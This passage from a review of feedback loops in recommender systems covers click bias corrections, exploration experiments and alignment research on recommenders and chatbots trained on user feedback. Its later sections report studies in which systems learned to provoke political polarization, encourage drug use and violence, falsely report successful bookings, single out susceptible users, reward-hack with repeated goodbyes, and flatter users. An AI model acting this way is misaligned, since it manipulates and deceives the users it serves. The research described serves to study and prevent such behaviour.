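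### Correcting for position

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, since people rarely look far down a page of results. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) assumes that users click on a result if they examine it and find it relevant, and that the chance of examining it depends only on its position. It uses that chance as the propensity, so a click in a position that one user in five examines counts five times as much as a click in a position that everyone examines.

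The engine estimates these chances by occasionally swapping the top result with one further down. Suppose the same kind of result gets 30 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 6 in fifth. Its relevance has not changed, so users must be examining fifth place one-fifth as often as first. The method needs only this ratio, because multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which ranking comes out best. Swapping also harms search results much less than shuffling the whole page.

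Joachims and colleagues tested this correction on a live search engine for scientific articles, using a week of swaps and three weeks of clicks. They trained one ranker with the correction and one without, then mixed both rankers' results into single lists and counted which ranker's results drew more clicks. The corrected ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The test was small, but it compared the rankers with real users under the same conditions. In simulations, more clicks hardly improved the uncorrected ranker, while the corrected one approached the performance of a ranker trained on complete relevance judgements. Overestimating small propensities did little harm to the corrected ranker, but underestimating them could seriously hurt its performance.

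A much larger dataset gave less encouraging results. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet et al., 2024) tested the corrections on parts of a collection of 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. They consistently improved predictions of clicks, but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. The researchers also trained language models from scratch on the clicks and scored them by how near the top they ranked relevant documents. The best uncorrected model scored 8.48, and the same model with propensity weighting scored 7.45. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, scored 9.54 without learning from any clicks.

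Position bias was clearly present in the Baidu data, since four different methods produced similar estimates of it. Hager and colleagues suggest two other explanations for the result: experts and users may disagree about what is relevant, and the experts judged documents from the top 1,000 candidates, whereas the clicks came only from the top ten. The result therefore does not contradict the live test, in which users were the judges. But it shows that removing a known bias from clicks does not guarantee better results by another standard. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) extends the corrections by estimating propensities for whole queries as well as single results.

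### Adjusting for repeated retraining

The methods above correct a log once, but in a feedback loop each retraining changes what the next log contains, so the propensities keep changing. In the model of the loop that Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) use in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, past responses affect the next recommendations only through the system's current estimates of what users like. They point out that the platform has those estimates and chose the rule that turns them into recommendations, so it can calculate the propensities instead of guessing them.

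Their algorithm, causal adjustment for feedback loops, repeats four steps:

1. Recommend items with some randomness, and record the probability of each recommendation.
2. Collect users' ratings.
3. Calculate a weight for every rating collected so far.
4. Retrain the model with those weights.

The method makes three assumptions besides the model of the loop. First, recommending a film to Ben must not affect how Ana rates anything in the same round. Second, Ana's response to a given film must follow the same pattern whenever she sees it. Third, every film must have some chance of reaching every user in at least one round. This last condition is weaker than the usual one, which requires a chance in every round and so rules out any service that never recommends the same item twice.

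In the simplest case, the system makes one recommendation per step and never repeats one. If there are *n* possible pairs of user and item, a rating collected at step *s* has this weight at step *t*:

$$W = \frac{n}{n-s}\left(t - s + \frac{n-t}{n-s+1}\cdot\frac{1}{P}\right)$$

where *P* is the probability that the system would choose that pair at step *s*. Take 100 pairs and a rating from step 10, when 91 pairs were still available.

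| Probability of the recommendation | Weight at step 50 | Weight at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the random rate (10/91) | 50 | 100 |
| The random rate (1/91) | 100 | 100 |
| A tenth of the random rate (1/910) | 600 | 100 |

Plain inverse weighting would make the last rating count 100 times as much as the first. Here the ratio is 12 at step 50 and falls to 1 by step 100, when the log contains every pair and there is nothing left to correct.

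Krauth and colleagues compared their method with earlier corrections in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. The average squared error was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with theirs. The test was fairly easy because each user's 100 highest-ranked items were ten times as likely to be recommended as the rest, while many real services give most of the catalogue almost no chance of being recommended.

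They also ran a comparison that Chaney and colleagues' study of homogenization lacked, retraining the same algorithm at every step on responses either to its own recommendations or to random items. In a simulated world based on MovieLens ratings, training on responses to its own recommendations made users' lists more alike, and the correction reduced the effect. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulated world, the uncorrected recommender made users' lists less alike than training on random items did, and the correction made them more alike.

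This is significant evidence against confounding as a general explanation for homogenization. It is also in tension with the preliminary trial in which Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting reduced homogenization, though the two studies are not directly comparable. Krauth and colleagues measured the overlap between recommended lists for all pairs of users, while Chaney and colleagues measured what users consumed and mostly compared matched pairs. Still, a correction that makes predictions more accurate may not make users less alike. The correction did improve accuracy in both worlds, though training on random items usually improved it more. Krauth and colleagues' 2025 journal version again relies on simulated environments, so the method still needs to be tested on a live service.

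### What weighting cannot recover

If the service in the first example never showed Western to anyone, the corrected average would be 500/2,000, or 0.25. The formula would treat the missing film as though the recommender had predicted it perfectly. Services that sort by score create this problem constantly, since a film just below the cut-off has no chance of appearing. The position correction can work with a fixed ranking because users vary in how far down they look, but it too provides no information about results that never appear on the page.

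Wrong propensities are harder to notice. Suppose half of the users are fans of westerns and have an 18% chance of seeing the film, while the rest have a 2% chance. The overall rate is still 10%. The predictions are off by 1 star for fans and 3 stars for everyone else, so the average error for the film is still 2 stars. The log contains 90 ratings from fans and 10 from others. An analyst who uses 10% for everybody calculates

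$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 10 \times 3}{0.1 \times 1{,}000} = 1.2$$

for the film's average error. The right propensities would give 2. More data from the same service would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. If the service has a record of who likes westerns, the analyst can include it. If people came to the film through a friend's tip, there may be no record to include.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing. People clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the system expected the top one to be popular, and 6.2% of the time otherwise, so a popular top advertisement seemed to help the one below. But when the researchers split the pages into two groups by how popular the system expected the *second* advertisement to be, the pattern reversed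 in both. With a popular top advertisement, the click rate on the second was 4.8% instead of 5.1% in one group, and 15.6% instead of 18.1% in the other. The likely reason is that people looking for something to buy click more on every advertisement. Bottou and colleagues warn that another, unmeasured influence could reverse the conclusion again.

### Exploration and its costs

A service can avoid these problems by randomizing some of its decisions. Random choices do not depend on a user's tastes, so they cannot create a misleading correlation, and the service knows the propensities because it set them.

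Bottou and colleagues randomized the minimum score that an advertisement needed to appear above Bing's search results, multiplying it on each page by a random number usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks and reweighted them to estimate what would have happened under many other settings. To check the method, they ran a separate test with the minimum lowered by 18%, and the results closely matched their estimates. Randomization slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

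Their approach also shows engineers what kind of data they are missing. It separates uncertainty from having too few pages, which more of the same data will reduce, from uncertainty about settings the randomization rarely tried, which requires a different experiment to reduce. The estimates describe only immediate effects, because they assume that users and advertisers would not have changed their behaviour in response to the new setting.

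Randomizing over a whole catalogue harms the service more than adjusting a threshold does. In the Kuaishou data described earlier, users played much less of random videos than of ordinary recommendations. If one recommendation in a hundred were random and nothing else changed, the average share of a video that users played would fall by only about 0.6%. However, a random sample spread over millions of videos would contain very few responses to each one.

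Large platforms therefore tend to explore selectively. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe experiments at Google on a short-video service with billions of users in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. They note that ordinary A/B tests often show that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. This is partly because both groups share a catalogue, so when exploration helps a good new video find its audience, the control group can watch it too.

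To prevent this, the researchers divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users saw only its own set of videos. The treatment group's feed reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. The researchers counted only the positive responses a video received after it stopped appearing in those places. The number of videos that passed 100 such responses within a week rose by 119%. The number that passed 10 million within three months rose by 54%, so exploration was finding future hits as well as helping obscure videos.

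The evidence that this benefits users is less direct. In another experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that enlarging the pool of successful videos would raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but losing videos that people already enjoy may affect satisfaction more than gaining new ones. The satisfaction measure is also a prediction based on surveys.

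A third experiment tested exploration for six weeks. The system ranked each video by a score drawn at random from its range of plausible scores, so videos with uncertain scores sometimes moved up. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. Of the three results, this is the best for judging exploration as a remedy, because the experiment measured users' responses to exploration itself. It does not show how much of the benefit came from better training data and how much from users enjoying newer videos.

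*PIE* (2023) describes an experiment on a video recommender designed to separate those two effects. One group saw exploratory videos, and the system learned from their responses. A second group saw exploratory videos, but the system did not learn from their responses. A third saw no exploratory videos but had a recommender trained on the exploration data. Exploration as a whole strengthened users' connections with creators, but the extra training data alone made no difference on most measures. Adding a little randomness may therefore not be enough to repair a confounded model.

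A test's length can matter as much as its design. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports a nine-week experiment in which an app ranked podcasts by their predicted effect on long-term listening. By week eight, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher. According to the paper, early measurements can severely underestimate such effects. The Spotify system that Feijer and colleagues tested in 2025 also used a little exploration, but the test did not isolate the effect of exploration.

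### Preferences that the system helped to form

The corrections treat a user's preferences as a fixed table with missing entries, but recommendations can change the entries. Suppose that when Ana joined, she would have enjoyed 50% of all heist films and 50% of all musicals. After a year of mostly heist films, she would enjoy 80% of heist films and 30% of musicals. A correction that gives equal weight to responses from both periods will estimate 65% and 40%, which don't match her tastes in either period.

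Krauth and colleagues suggest letting the model's preferences vary with time. Engineers would then have to specify how tastes change, and the models of reinforcement and boredom discussed earlier predict changes in opposite directions. Recent random recommendations would reveal Ana's current tastes more reliably, but they could also change those tastes, as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, where a little randomness made a user's interests run away faster.

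Even if the service solves all of this and measures the 80% and 30% exactly, it still has to decide what to recommend. It could serve Ana's present tastes, offer more musicals in case she comes to enjoy them again, or ask her which she would prefer. More data on what she would watch tonight cannot settle this, because people who favour different policies can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether a preference deserves the same weight when the service helped to produce it. An experiment could show what Ana would have liked after a more varied year, but that would only add another set of preferences to choose from. An accurate estimate also does not remove a system's incentive to change its users. Context swapping, a remedy from alignment research, targets that incentive.

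Serving a user's preference can be a mistake even if the system did not create that preference. In Luo and colleagues' account, the celebrity bedtime reminders worked as accidental exploration that made the recommender's estimates of what some users wanted more accurate, and those users stayed up later.

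## How alignment researchers modelled the same loop

A system designed to predict clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider the second method a form of cheating in news recommendation, because the designers wanted a system that predicts the interests people already have. A later paper examined whether a recommender would learn to manipulate political opinions, and another tried to penalize recommenders for changing what users want. All three papers used simulated users, so their results may partly reflect assumptions the researchers built into those users.

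### Incentives that a learner may not pursue

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses the service or what its existing users are interested in. For example, showing inflammatory articles can attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Such shifts are not always bad. A collision-warning system for drivers changes its own data by preventing some of the crashes it predicts.

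An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorized the answers, so an incentive to memorize them is present. Engineers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

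A news recommender has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. If it learns only from the immediate response to each article, it isn't rewarded when those users leave, so the incentive stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues were concerned that engineers might accidentally reveal it by changing the training method, even if they kept the task the same.

### A prisoner's dilemma with one player

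To find out when this happens, they built what they call unit tests, environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one of them, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers wanted an agent that considers only its present reward, so an agent passes the test only if it defects. Cooperating corresponds to a recommender giving up some clicks now to make its users more predictable later.

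Agents trained on immediate reward alone almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this change, many agents cooperated, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

A short calculation shows why. If a learner cooperates with probability *p* at every step, its average reward is

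$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)$$

The first term is the benefit the learner gets from its own earlier cooperation. That benefit is already fixed at any single step, so the learner does better by defecting. But population-based training compares whole learners, and those that cooperate more have higher average rewards.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner to enter that copy.

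| Average reward | Each stays in its own copy | The two swap at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates 90% of the time | −0.05 | −0.85 |
| Cooperates 10% of the time | −0.45 | 0.35 |

Swapping reverses the order, so selection now favours the learner that defects. In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

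Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can also reveal the incentive, without any selection among learners. It led to persistent cooperation in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. It can therefore estimate cooperation to be as valuable as defection, even though cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5. The researchers had to give these agents a particular starting point, including an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that starting point, the agents always learned to defect.

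### Selecting among news recommenders

The same researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. If a user of type *x* sees article type $\hat y$ at the top, two quantities change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003$$

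Here $g_x$ is the loyalty of that type of user, which determines how often they visit, and $W_{x,\hat y}$ is their interest in that type of article. The simulation then rescales the user type's vector of interests to length 1. People visit more often if they like what they see, and they become more interested in whatever the service shows them.

Each trial used 20 small neural networks to predict clicks, each with its own copy of the users. In 20 trials, the researchers selected the networks for accuracy after every ten steps, and they ran matching trials without selection. With selection, the networks became accurate sooner. The user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

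Krueger and colleagues say that they built the shift into the simulation. They found that selection increased it. But a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, and in this simulation that alone makes them more loyal, so the researchers compared learners at the same accuracy. Learners under selection caused less shift than the others below about 60% accuracy, and more shift only above that level.

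This comparison helps but does not settle the matter, because accuracy is partly a result of the shift. A learner has an easier task once its audience has shrunk to one type of user, so two learners may be equally accurate for different reasons. The 60% figure is also hard to reconcile with the published equations, which make the chance of a click proportional to $e^{W}$. With ten interests and a vector of length 1, no article type can have more than about a 24% chance. The simulation may have used a scaling factor that the equations omit. The results held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

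Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. The method requires that no learner return to the same users before the next selection, and the setup of 20 learners with selection every ten steps met that condition. Yet swapping had little effect on how far users shifted, and it hampered learning in the trials without selection. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the copies of the simulation became different from one another, so a good recommendation in one could be bad in another. Groups of real users would differ in the same way. Swapping is also meant to remove only the learner's incentive to change users, but in this simulation every recommendation changes the user whether or not the learner gains from it.

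### User tampering

Population-based training is an unusual way to train a recommender. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied reinforcement learning, which large platforms such as Facebook had begun to use. In this method, a system learns which sequence of actions earns the most total reward. Engineers choose it because it accounts for later effects, so they cannot assume that incentives to change users will stay hidden.

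Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the resulting rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. A simple diagram of a recommender would include only its recommendations, its record of clicks and its reward. To show what is missing, they describe two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics and the other has friends in the cover photos, so they will probably respond differently to an article about national politics. Because their click records are the same, the diagram also needs a variable for each user's actual interests, which recommendations can change.

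```
first recommendation ──→ first response ──→ reward
         │
         ↓
  user's interests ──→ second response ──→ reward
                              ↑
                    second recommendation
```

The designers want the system to earn reward along the top path, by making good recommendations. But another path runs from the first recommendation through the user's interests to a later reward. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on any variable that lies on a path from a decision to a reward. The diagram shows only that influencing the user's interests *could* increase reward. Whether it does depends on whether some interests yield more reward than others.

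Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can increase its expected reward by influencing the user's interests. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations could not affect interests. By this definition, a recommender that changes users by accident is not tampering with them.

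They distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that calculates its reward. A recommender that tampers with users does not change that function, which still counts clicks as its designers intended. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering therefore do not apply. Another remedy would score recommendations against a model of what the user wanted at the start, but that model would become outdated if the user developed a new interest independently of the recommender.

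### Provoking the user

To test whether a system would exploit this opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that recommends 30 political posts to each user, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five kinds of user differ in how likely they are to click on posts from each source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises by some factor, up to a limit of 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users.

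Under this rule, the service can get more clicks by provoking users. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1, and the service shows some right-wing posts first and then only left-wing ones.

| Right-wing posts shown first | Expected clicks out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 18.0 |
| 12 | 14.7 |

The researchers trained a recommender by Q-learning, without giving it the rule. It learned a three-phase strategy. For left-wing users, it mostly used the first quarter of the posts to find out what they liked, showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It used the same strategy on four kinds of user that were not included in training.

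Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the users, but not the plan for exploiting it. They don't report removing the effect and retraining the recommender, which is the comparison their own definition calls for. Still, it is hard to see why else the recommender would show a user a run of posts that they click on only 10% of the time. Centrists received mostly what they already liked, as one would expect, because the polarizing effect did not apply to them.

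A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept to the one with the best results so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training led to the manipulative strategy even though a safer one would have done about as well. But the simple recommender also polarized people by accident. The ten random posts would include about three from the opposing side, which in the example above would raise the user's chance of clicking from 40% to 53%. Its rewards therefore do not show how well a recommender could do without polarizing anyone.

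The rule is also questionable. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. But in the 2020 Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, users who saw more content from the other side did not become measurably more polarized. The simulation is good evidence that a reinforcement learner can find and exploit a weakness in its users, but it is not evidence that real users have this particular weakness.

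### Penalizing preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a company to check how a recommender might change its users before releasing it, and to train a safer one. A model first learns from old logs how users' preferences change in response to what they see. The company then uses this model to simulate how a new recommender would affect those users, and penalizes the recommender during training for changes that might be harmful.

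This requires some way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Carroll and colleagues choose two reference points that they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good change. The first is the user's initial preferences, and the second is the preferences the user would have developed under a random recommender, through what they call natural preference shifts. They describe the first as very crude, since people often change their minds for good reasons. Random recommendations are also only a rough substitute for having no recommender, and Jiang and colleagues had found that simulated interests can drift even when recommendations are random.

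Each item a user chooses then gets three scores: $r$ for how well it suits the user's current preferences, $r_0$ for the initial ones and $r_{\text{nat}}$ for the natural ones. The penalties are the gaps between the first score and the other two:

$$r - \nu_1 (r - r_0) - \nu_2 (r - r_{\text{nat}})$$

With both weights set to 1/3, this becomes the average of the three scores. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight.

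In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preferences. Users start at around 130°. Under random recommendations they tend to drift towards 80°, their "natural" preferences, while a recommender trained for long-run engagement pushes them towards 270°. For a user who has moved to 270°, an item there scores 1 by their current preferences, −0.77 by their initial ones and −0.98 by their natural ones, for a total of −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130° and chosen an item there, the scores would be 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64.

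The researchers first trained and tested recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences change, which they call the oracle condition. The short-run recommenders in this table consider only the next choice.

| Total score by | Short-run, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Short-run, penalty | Long-run, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
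| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender trained for the long run had the highest engagement and the lowest sum. With the penalty, its sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, and its engagement fell by about 30%.

The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum, so its rise shows only that the training worked. Whether users were better off depends on whether the two reference points are good ones. The fall in engagement is more informative because it measures the downside of restraining the recommenders in this simulation.

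A real company would not know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a model learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. They trained recommenders on this model and tested them on the "true" users. The method still worked: the sum was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the sum for the unpenalized one at 7.17, more than twice the true value, which made that manipulative recommender look much safer than it was. The histories also came from recommenders that made many random choices, so they were more varied than an ordinary log would be.

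The simulation again had a built-in opportunity for manipulation. Simulated users behaved more predictably when their preferences were near 80°, and especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. Carroll and colleagues say they chose this set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. They add that not all real settings will have this property.

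### Whose preferences should count?

Penalties that discourage a recommender from changing users also discourage changes that users would welcome. Krueger and colleagues had already warned that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They generally favoured having no incentive either way, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

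Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) follow that approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They train a system to ignore any reward that its actions produce through a "delicate" part of the world, such as users' preferences. In the diagram above, the recommender would get no credit for reward that comes through the user's interests. It might still change those interests, but not in order to earn reward. Carroll and colleagues object that systems can influence users harmfully without aiming to, and cite the earlier simulations of feedback loops as evidence.

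Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked whether any objective could avoid both problems. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist by showing them conspiracy videos. The user hates the first video, which scores −100, but each later one scores +100 because the user's views have changed. A system that adds up the user's reactions as they occur, as recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do, will show the videos whenever it looks more than two steps ahead.

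Judging everything by the user's initial preferences prevents this, but if the user starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing conspiracy videos forever, even if the user would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They do not conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

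### Language models trained on user feedback

Companies can train chatbots on their users' reactions, much as they train recommenders on clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such training might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on conversations that simulated users had rated highly or poorly. The same model played the users and rated the conversations, except in one setting where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings.

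Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In a version of the first test where only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their character descriptions and behaved well with everyone else.

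The obvious remedies were unreliable. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes encouraged subtler manipulation. In the booking test, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the changes.

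Williams and colleagues built the rewards for bad behaviour into their simulated users. They concede that one of their four settings, in which users enjoy acting on harmful advice and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. But they did not tell the chatbot which tactics to use, and it learned them despite its safety training. If, as they argue, a small minority of susceptible users is enough for a chatbot to learn such tactics, the result also depends less on how typical the simulated users are. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained language models to win over simulated audiences, suggests that real users might discourage some of this behaviour, because they can check facts elsewhere and punish a model for making things up.

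Much of this behaviour is not user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it. In the conversations about drugs and violence, the chatbot gave one reply and received one rating. It exploited a weakness the user already had and gained nothing from changing the user's later behaviour. The harmful-advice setting is closer to user tampering, because the chatbot influenced what users did and benefited from their later ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where theory predicts more manipulation. They found no significant increase in harm compared with shorter conversations, possibly because the training was unstable.

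*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users. People can react to a Meta chatbot's messages with a heart, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand. Researchers at Meta trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as one of three rewards for a new chatbot. They then compared three versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

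| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had not finished. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. This is a clear case of reward hacking with real users. The researchers measured reactions to messages and did not follow users' preferences over time, so the study does not show that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted. The 9.7% increase is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person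 may have sent many.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small live test suggested that users liked it. The update also included several other changes, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the ratings mattered. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

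The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users. It also finds only limited evidence on how much this and other factors will increase models' ability to manipulate people.

The effect of user feedback on a model also depends on who its users are, and Krueger and colleagues' other simulated shift was a change in users. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. They then asked both copies survey questions that divide the parties and had not been used in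 the training.

The copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of the questions, depending on the model. Some of those differences may be random, and the researchers did not train pairs of copies on the same audience to check. But in all five runs with each of three models, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats favoured more. Neither copy had an incentive to attract or repel particular users. Each learned from its own audience, so removing incentives would not prevent this kind of drift.

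It is less certain that the whole loop would then sustain itself, because Törnberg and colleagues combined users' choices with repeated retraining only in a simulation. They also found a way to weaken it. In a single test on a smaller model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the population as a whole. One company could pool feedback this way across its own models. But Grok and Claude belong to competitors, which would have to share their feedback or each try to hear from people who prefer the other's product.

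## How far the two sets of concepts match

Recommender researchers and alignment researchers both study systems that affect the data they learn from. Recommender researchers mostly study how that influence changes the log, the catalogue and the users, whether or not the system gains from it, while alignment researchers mostly ask whether the system gains. Concepts from the two fields that look like synonyms therefore often overlap only partly.

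| Recommender research | Alignment research | In common | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic confounding | Auto-induced distributional shift | The system's outputs affect its later data | Confounding leads analysts to misread the data, while a shift changes the data |
| Accuracy or clicks as the measure of success | Proxy objective | A number stands in for what people value | An accuracy score can mislead even if nobody optimizes it |
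| Popularity bias | Reward hacking | A system can score well by favouring a few outputs | Popular items are often good recommendations |
| Homogenization of users | Loss of variety in language-model output | Rare choices can disappear over repeated training | People choose what enters a recommender's log |

Machine-learning theorists have a framework, performative prediction, that can describe both fields' concerns in the same notation.

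### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a later review with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

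Let θ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people generate once the model is in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a data point *z*, its *performative risk* is its average error on the data it gives rise to:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. Retraining takes only the predictions into account. Each round fits the best model to the data that the previous model produced:

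$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining no longer changes it, meaning it is the best model for the data it induces. The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, and a model's influence on the data lowers that risk if it makes prediction easier.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, restated here with films. Let *x* be 1 for a thriller and −1 for a musical. The model predicts that a user will watch a film with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is

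$$\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$$

where μ is the user's own preference for thrillers over musicals and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. With squared error, the stable and optimal models are

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 as engineers retrain it, and approaches 0.25.

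| Model | θ | Predicted chance of watching a thriller | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
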